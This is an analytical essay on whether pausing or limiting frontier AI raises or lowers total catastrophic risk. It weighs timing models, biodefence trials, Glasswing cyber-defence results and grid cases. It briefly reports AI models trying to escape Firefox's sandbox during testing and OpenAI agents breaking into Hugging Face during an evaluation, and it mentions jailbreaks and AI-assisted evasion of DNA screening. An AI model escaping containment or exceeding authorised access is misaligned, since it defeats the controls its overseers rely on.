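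The last three rows are transition risks from other technologies, which total about 8% over the century. McAleese thinks they make the answer uncertain because they are nearly as large as Ord's figure for AI. He suggests that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other risks are larger than AI risk or growing. But the break-even rule depends much more on how quickly each risk changes than on which is larger. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09% a year. If AI risk starts at 50%, it has to fall by only about 0.05 percentage points a year to justify waiting, and McAleese expects it to fall twenty times as fast. His estimates therefore support delay more strongly than he suggests, unless the other technologies arrive all at once or safety research achieves far less than he guesses.

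Ord's estimates are one philosopher's judgements, and they predate the AI models that now help biologists. Only the estimates of natural risks have much evidence behind them. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals to conclude that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

Much higher figures for background risk usually include disasters that humanity might survive. Baum cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year, which is 100 to 1,000 times Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Both could be right, since civilisation might recover from a nuclear war. But someone who uses 1% as the background risk in the rule also has to count AI disasters of the same size. Comparing all nuclear wars with AI extinction alone would make delay look much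 worse than it is.

### Three assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar view as an objection to its own call for early preparation. According to this objection, an aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems, so people can leave them until it arrives. The argument is strongest for work that AI would soon overtake, such as searching for new drugs by hand. It is weaker for political problems. A superintelligence could design a nuclear weapons treaty, but governments would still have to sign and obey it. The exception would be a superintelligence with the power to force them, which many people would consider a catastrophe in itself.

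If AI removes only part of the background risk, waiting adds less risk. Suppose background risk is 1% a year and a successful launch halves it. A ten-year delay then lowers total risk if AI risk falls from 10% to below about 5.3%. If a launch removes all background risk, AI risk must fall below 0.5%.

The rule also leaves open whether delay makes AI safer. McAleese expects safety research to progress steadily on average, but he says it could slow down if researchers solve the easy problems first. It could also speed up if more researchers join the field, or if their work becomes more useful as the systems they study come to resemble the first superintelligence. And if a pause stops AI training but chips keep improving, many more groups will be able to afford a superintelligence when the pause ends. This "hardware overhang" could make the eventual launch more dangerous.

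*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this problem mathematically for an AI laboratory. It first assumes that, after a pause, the laboratory goes through the same stages of development at the same pace as it would have without the pause. A month's delay is then worthwhile if that month's research reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the laboratory faces while it waits. The assumption fails when the laboratory's computing power grows during the pause, because it may then move faster than before when it resumes.

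The effect of a delay also depends on what rivals do. If a careful company pauses and a careless one catches up, the delay has not made the world safer. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, pausing is rational for a country when the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds its expected gain from racing. Two rivals may both meet this condition, and then neither needs a treaty to make pausing worthwhile. But if only one does, the break-even rule will overstate the benefit of its pause.

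Finally, the rule treats background risk as independent of AI. Bostrom expects that systems somewhat below AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of armed drones or raise tensions between major powers. Some of this danger comes from existing models and would remain during a pause on new ones, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also counts such a danger. The rest would come from new models, so a limit would delay it. If the chance of an engineered pandemic grows mainly because biological AI improves, a limit lowers background risk. That risk is then a reason to slow AI development, though some people cite it as a reason to speed it up.

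### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will die within months. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day and, without a medical revolution, everyone now alive will eventually die.

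*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. According to a preface to the online version, an analysis focused on existential risk was set aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and factors the paper leaves out would matter to an overall judgement.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, it cures ageing, and people then die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, so they live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

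(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. He assumes a death rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 afterwards. AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is:

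t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. If AI risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105, the best delay is about eight months. If AI risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

Bostrom adds three assumptions one at a time. He first discounts future years of life by 3% a year, then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and finally assumes that people are averse to gambling with the years they already expect to have. The table gives the best delay in each model when the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year.

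| Model | AI risk 5% at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With better life after the launch as well | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With aversion to gambling as well | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These delays end long before AI is safe. In the last model, if AI risk starts at 50%, people launch AI when the risk is still about 21%.

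Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In one version of this model, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, and then progress slows further. The best pause after AGI is built is often between about four months and 1.3 years, though longer for some very dangerous systems. In many versions, people now alive would also benefit from reaching AGI sooner. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this advice, a limit on training frontier models would usually come too early, and a temporary limit on releasing a finished AGI would be much more useful.

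He doesn't recommend any particular policy, because a pause can go wrong in many ways. A temporary ban may become permanent, or development may move to less careful countries. He also warns that if a pause exempts national security, AI work may shift from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. A government that exempted case C on security grounds would have to guard against this.

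### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's models imply that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch than younger people do, but that depends on how dangerous they think the launch is and how quickly it could become safer.

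The 97% figure also shows how little the simplest model takes into account. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be acceptable under the model, because the survivors would live so long that average life expectancy would still rise. Most people would call that a monstrous crime. Bostrom's later models give more cautious results, but they also add up years of life, so they don't separately account for a right not to be killed for other people's benefit.

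Another weakness is that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to cut death rates sharply without AGI. He calculates the effect of such a fall and accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment developed without AGI could make a much longer delay worthwhile, perhaps 50 years. People who expect such treatments within a few decades, perhaps with help from narrow AI, would have less reason to hurry.

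Bostrom's results come mainly from ordinary deaths. He uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than 25 times the background risk implied by Ord's estimates. At that rate, each person has about a 22% chance of dying within ten years, mostly from age-related disease. Those deaths are a serious harm of delay, but they are not the kind of catastrophe that limits on AI are meant to address, because humanity continues. Someone can therefore accept all of Bostrom's calculations and still believe that delay makes human extinction less likely.

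How much that matters depends on the value of future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom defended very long delays for their sake. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, identifies that paper as the basis for treating AI differently from housing, medicine or even war, and rejects the argument. Even without it, delay may protect people alive now from an AI catastrophe.

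### Faster growth and long-term survival

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a different argument against delay, one that takes the distant future into account. They assume the yearly risk of a human-made catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. Humanity may now be at a dangerous level, able to destroy itself but not yet able to protect itself well. If it stays there forever, a catastrophe is certain to happen at some point. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period and lowers total risk, even if it raises the risk for a few years.

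They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because wealthier people lose less by giving up some consumption and have a better future to protect. Risk may therefore rise with economic development and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. In one illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1% and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead along the same technological path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

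This conclusion applies to state risks, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner are much less certain about transition risks. If each new technology carries the same risk no matter when people develop it, speeding up changes only when the danger comes. But if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, speeding up can make survival less likely. The danger from superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, so their main result doesn't settle whether to hurry towards it.

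Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, including the protective ones. They give a counterexample in which safety improves at its own pace, regardless of other technology. Faster progress can then bring dangerous inventions before people can manage them, and reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could fit this counterexample if capabilities grow with computing power while safety research needs years of human work. A limit on frontier models is also much narrower than a slowdown of the whole economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour measures against existential risk if they are well targeted and slow general progress only a little.

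### How long people can afford to wait

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors took a stricter position in 2023, arguing that developers should reduce the existential risk from AI to a negligible level before going ahead. The break-even rule shows when this would be the safest policy. If AI risk is 10% now and can fall almost to zero, a wait of up to about 3,500 years is safer than an immediate launch at a background risk of 0.003% a year. The limit falls to about a century at 0.1% and ten years at 1%. Ord's estimates therefore leave time for a great deal of safety research. But it would be a mistake to keep waiting after progress has nearly stopped, because each further year would add background risk and remove almost no AI risk.

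People can also make waiting safer by reducing other dangers. McAleese recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach Bostrom named differential technological development. Baum argues that improving human life in general would make a gamble on AGI less tempting.

Exempting narrow protective systems would serve the same purpose. Suppose background risk is 1% a year, and cases A and B, together with other narrow systems, cut it to 0.8%. If AI risk is 10% now, a ten-year delay lowers total risk if AI risk falls below about 2.5% with those systems, or below 0.5% without them. Supporters of a long pause on frontier models therefore have their own reason to exempt the vaccine model and the grid system, provided these systems don't add comparable dangers or speed up the frontier research that the pause is meant to stop.

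## How much do AI systems reduce other catastrophic risks?

Exempting protective systems makes a pause on frontier AI safer only if those systems lower the risk of other catastrophes. Developers can often show that a system works in a test, and sometimes that it helps people in ordinary use, but a regulator can't tell from either how much it changes the chance of a catastrophe. For example, a model might design an antibody that blocks a virus in the laboratory, and doctors might find that patients who receive it recover more often. But if factories can't produce enough doses, the chance that a pandemic kills millions could be almost unchanged. Since nobody can count the catastrophes a system has prevented, estimates of its effect come from forecasts or from breaking the path to a catastrophe into steps.

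### Biodefence

AI could help against pandemics. Companies that make DNA to order could use it to spot customers trying to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Health agencies could use it to recognise an unfamiliar pathogen from genetic sequences in hospital or sewage samples. Once an outbreak has begun, scientists could use it to design vaccines and antibodies.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, wants DNA companies to screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and to verify their customers. It also proposes a central AI system that would detect when someone splits a suspicious order into fragments, and would model how the ordered sequences might affect human cells before anyone makes the DNA. It proposes using AI to detect outbreaks early, too. These uses of AI are still proposals, and they would depend on much besides AI. For example, a detection model can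 examine only the samples that hospitals and sewage works send for sequencing, and its alarms help only if officials act on them.

Vaccine design is easier to judge because the covid-19 pandemic showed how long each stage takes. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Nearly all of the eleven months in between went on trials, production and review, so a model that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days.

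Moderna worked so quickly partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target. With a less familiar pathogen, the design stage could take much longer, and a model like the one in case A might save months. It could also design vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak, or reduce the number of candidates that fail in trials. Those benefits would be much larger than saving two days, but they are harder to demonstrate in advance.

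*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

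On these figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI added, but little of this reduction comes from protective AI. Protection against jailbreaks is itself a limit on AI, and a company can check a customer's identity without an advanced model. An AI screening tool reduces risk further only by catching dangerous orders that simpler checks would miss. The experts' estimates also concern a danger created by AI, whereas case A is meant to lower risks that exist without AI. And an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is much smaller than a catastrophe that kills many millions.

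### A trial of AI help for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps untrained people with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks, the last of which was to produce a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

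Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. AI may have helped with some parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% successfully grew human cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

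The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17% in the AI group, over ten points above the internet group's.

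A difference of ten points could matter a great deal. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to model attacks by lone individuals. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. But Hong and colleagues' participants had a much easier task than a real attacker would. They were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they never had to combine the steps into one project.

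The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The AI group began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and received GPT-5 only after six weeks. Those models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. Users may also have become better at working with LLMs. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

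AI could still be useful to vaccine researchers despite the poor result for novices. Experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, which Hong and colleagues suggest may explain why AI has worked well with trained scientists elsewhere. If so, an exemption that limited case A to established laboratories would give it to the people who could benefit most.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised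 it.

| Source | Situation | Median yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |
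| Parry and colleagues | Before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | After the results | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A repeat trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had put the risk at 1.5% if an AI matched virologists on the written test, which most of them expected only after 2030. o3 had done so by April 2025, yet the people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still put the risk at 0.3%. The groups were different, and the later survey also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, but that wider definition should have raised the estimate. Experts apparently expect a result to raise their estimates, then barely change them when it happens. A regulator can use these forecasts to see which developments experts consider important, but they are too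 unstable to show whether case A would remove 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points of risk.

### Cyber defence

Defenders have used AI on a much larger scale in cybersecurity, under an arrangement very close to case C. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing programme, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It withheld the model from the public because, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

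The best documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers had tried earlier models, but these raised too many false alarms. They then built software that lets a model write and run its own test cases and discard any suspected flaw it can't reproduce. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of them were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and some flaws found in this work had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

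This has had a practical benefit, since millions of people now run a safer browser. But an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, because the browser keeps each website in a restricted process. Mozilla also doesn't check whether each flaw could be used in an actual attack. Its engineers saw the models repeatedly try to escape the restricted process by a route that an earlier design change had closed, so some of the browser's protection came from ordinary engineering done before these models existed.

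Other partners reported similar finds. By late May they had together found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 rated high or critical. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there.

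| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in the software | 629 |

The stages overlap only partly, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. About 12% of the reported flaws had been repaired by November. In May, 75 of the 530 more serious reported flaws (14%) had been repaired, and Anthropic expected many more repairs soon. The November share is low partly because Anthropic sent many of the reports in the autumn, but it doesn't suggest that maintainers are catching up. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

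Independent researchers have questioned even these numbers. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but Stenberg's experience is direct evidence of how useful the reports are to the person who has to deal with them.

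A repair also protects users only once they install it. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that Google had found at least one criminal operation in which AI turns a newly released repair into a working attack with no human involved. Finding and fixing a flaw may therefore put people who install updates slowly in more danger for a while.

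The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the world is. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that about 95,000 software flaws had been catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, and only around 200 of them were on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Most repairs probably never stop an attack, though attackers with better AI may start to use many more of the remaining flaws.

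A catastrophic cyberattack would have to disable essential systems in many places at once and keep them from recovering. Repairs to shared components do most to prevent that, because a single flaw could expose a huge number of systems. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that protects communications on billions of devices. The flaw made it possible to forge security certificates, and the maintainers have fixed it. The fix makes a very widespread attack harder, but nobody has shown that such an attack was likely or that it would have caused a catastrophe. The claim that case C lowers catastrophic risk is therefore a reasonable but unquantified inference from good results in use.

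### Electricity grids

Grid operators have long used statistical models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Many local networks also have automatic switches that isolate a fault and send power around it. The system in case B would add to these tools by predicting where a storm will bring down lines, detecting equipment that is about to fail, or finding the quickest order for reconnecting customers. Engineers can test such a system by comparing its forecasts with what later happened. Once it is in use, they can measure whether fewer customers lose power and whether outages are shorter.

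Neither measure is much use for estimating catastrophic risk, because even very large power failures usually end quickly. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and operators had restored nearly all supply by the next morning. A catastrophic failure would leave a large region without electricity for weeks or months, until water, food and medical care ran short. That would probably require something that destroyed equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, or prevented operators from restarting the grid. An AI system could halve the length of ordinary power cuts without reducing the risk of either.

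In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled power stations and gas equipment while demand for heating was very high. The grid came close to a complete collapse, which would have caused a much longer outage, and the operator cut off millions of homes to prevent it. More than 200 people died. A better forecast would have given people more time to prepare, but it couldn't have supplied the missing power. Power stations needed protection against the cold, which costs money and doesn't require AI.

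AI can do more to prevent a catastrophe when the danger comes from a chain of small failures that operators don't notice in time. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, overloaded lines kept failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A second system that independently recognised the problem might have stopped the blackout from spreading. But the blackout began with operators trusting software that had stopped working, and if engineers come to rely on an AI system, its errors could affect the whole grid at once.

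New software also gives attackers another way into the grid. Hackers caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and Power Magazine predicts that AI will make such attacks faster and larger. It also reports that engineers often can't update the control equipment in substations and power stations without a planned shutdown, help from the manufacturer and a regulator's approval. Attackers don't face these delays, and Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, reports in *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (2026) that the median time between the disclosure of a flaw and the public release of a method for exploiting it was 24 days in 2025.

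Defenders of the grid can now use frontier models too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced access for about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house that uses models such as Mythos to find flaws in critical infrastructure and tell defenders how to fix them, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Both programmes can help defenders find flaws faster, but they can do much less about the wait for a planned shutdown.

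AI also directly strains the grid, because data centres need a lot of electricity and may start or stop using it suddenly. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies at once. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. Estimating AI's net effect on the grid means subtracting such dangers from the benefits of better forecasting. But very little of this danger comes from case B, since a forecasting model needs few computers. Most of it comes from large general-purpose models, so a limit on training them might make the grid somewhat safer.

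### Would a more capable model help?

A limit on AI reduces protection against other catastrophic risks only where a permitted system would do the job worse than a prohibited one. Even then, the loss may be small if something other than AI is holding the work back.

For cyber defence, the comparison that seems to favour the restricted model, Mythos Preview, most strongly comes from Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, led to fixes for 22 flaws in an earlier version, and that Mythos Preview then found 271. But Mozilla had greatly improved its harness in between, and it says both the model and the harness contributed. It also found many previously unknown flaws when it used the new harness with Opus 4.6. The better model therefore accounts for at most a twelvefold increase, and possibly much less.

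In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models do. Outside testers disagree. Anthropic reports that the security company XBOW called Mythos Preview "a significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's own test. Anthropic says public models can already find many flaws, but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. In three weeks, companies used one public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own code.

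Others may also find the same flaw without the restricted model. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. According to Hackaday, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found.

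Staff seem to matter more than the choice of model in getting flaws repaired. Mozilla and the open-source volunteers both received reports of flaws found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla had over 100 people contributing code, and it repaired all 271 flaws in a single release. The volunteers have repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the difference comes from Mozilla's ability to check the findings itself, which also takes staff.

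Suppose a project's volunteers can repair 20 flaws a month and a permitted model already finds 100. A stronger model that finds 1,000 won't lead to more repairs. It could still help by picking out the 20 most dangerous, but Claude hasn't been good at this so far. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

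A stronger model would be more useful if it could do the slow work itself. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install repairs written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. Unreliable repairs would replace known flaws with unknown ones, but if the repairs prove reliable, a shortage of volunteers will matter less and the quality of the model will matter more.

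In biodefence, the safeguards that experts expect to remove most of the added risk don't need a frontier model. Vaccines have to be tested and manufactured, however quickly someone designs them. A government that wants more protection from case A might therefore gain more by paying for spare manufacturing capacity and preparing trials in advance than by allowing a more capable model. The exception is a pathogen for which scientists can't find a workable vaccine with existing tools, because extra manufacturing capacity wouldn't help them find one.

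Case B needs the least capable AI of the three cases. A grid that lacks spare transformers or protection against cold will remain vulnerable with or without that AI.

The answer for case C may change if the bottleneck moves. Mozilla believes that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. A well-staffed team might repair everything that permitted models can detect, and would then need a stronger model to find the rest. Most open-source projects are far from that point and would benefit more from extra maintainers than from a better model.

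## Can protective systems be kept apart from dangerous ones?

Even where a stronger model would add protection, a regulator can safely exempt it only if the exemption doesn't also let through the systems the limit is meant to stop. This requires a boundary that inspectors can check and still holds as the technology changes.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, goes back to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for governments, companies and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). These institutions would identify which technologies in a whole portfolio raise a particular risk and which lower it, then try to make the protective ones arrive first. The paper's precedent is low-emission energy, which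 governments promoted to limit climate change.

Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which is based partly on that work, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology, such as the locks the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, changes the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the source, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less danger. The vaccine model (case A) is a defence against pathogens, and it may also be a substitute, because researchers who have it may not need a frontier model for the same work.

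Encryption shows why protective technology should come before the dangerous technology it guards against. A powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are trying to replace it before anyone builds one. If the replacements came after the computer, data protected by the old encryption would be vulnerable in the meantime.

Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to banning dangerous ones, partly because he reviewed past bans and found none that was completely effective. Bans tended to work when a technology needed large, visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. Frontier AI meets only the first condition, and small biological models meet none of them. A protective project also needs only one willing funder, while a single defector can defeat a ban.

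Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in a 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls the programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) writes that he wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He favours air filters, sewage monitoring and vaccines with openly published designs. This approach fits poorly with managed access to a frontier model (case C), where one company decides who may use the model for defence.

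Buterin was most persuaded by the objection that superintelligence might arrive before most of these defences. He proposed making people legally liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a vaccine model that ran on such chips. Consumer computers would keep working, and they might be enough to run the grid system (case B).

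A deeper objection is that nobody can predict technologies' effects well enough to sort the protective from the dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found that informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive, and that each side often thinks the answer is obvious. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance and superintelligence. In the 1960s Soviet censors had every reason to look for military uses, but they let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar. American engineers later used the work to build a stealth bomber.

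Sandberg accepts that such predictions are often unreliable. He thinks they are easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. They are hardest for general-purpose technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that prediction is "sometimes viable". The objection is therefore strong against a plan to steer technology for decades, but weaker against an exemption for one existing system that a regulator can test and review. Nielsen himself thinks the line between protective and dangerous technologies is often reasonably clear for current ones, and wants independent people to reassess it regularly.

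### Purpose, domain, capability and user

A rule that exempts systems built for protection would depend on intentions, which inspectors can't see and which can change. A company that designs vaccines might run out of money and sell its model to a buyer with other plans. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), researchers who build AI agents to break into networks mostly want to prepare defenders, and often say that their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use. A better underlying model would remove that reassurance without changing anyone's purpose. OpenAI was running its agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a legitimate purpose doesn't make a general system safe.

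*Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could build tools that work only when people are actually using them for defence. A security tool could come close by scanning only software whose owner has authorised the scan. An inspector can check whether the owner gave permission, but not why the user is running the scan.

A rule that exempts narrow systems based on their domain would work fairly well against loss of control but badly against misuse. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that future biological design tools could help people develop more harmful pathogens. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to detect them. A regulator could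 exclude models that handle viruses from the exemption, but that would also exclude case A.

Capability is harder to measure than domain, so lawmakers often use the cost of training or the amount of computing as a proxy. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Buterin discusses, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier example: training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year, and lowering the threshold to keep up would eventually cover small companies and even individuals.

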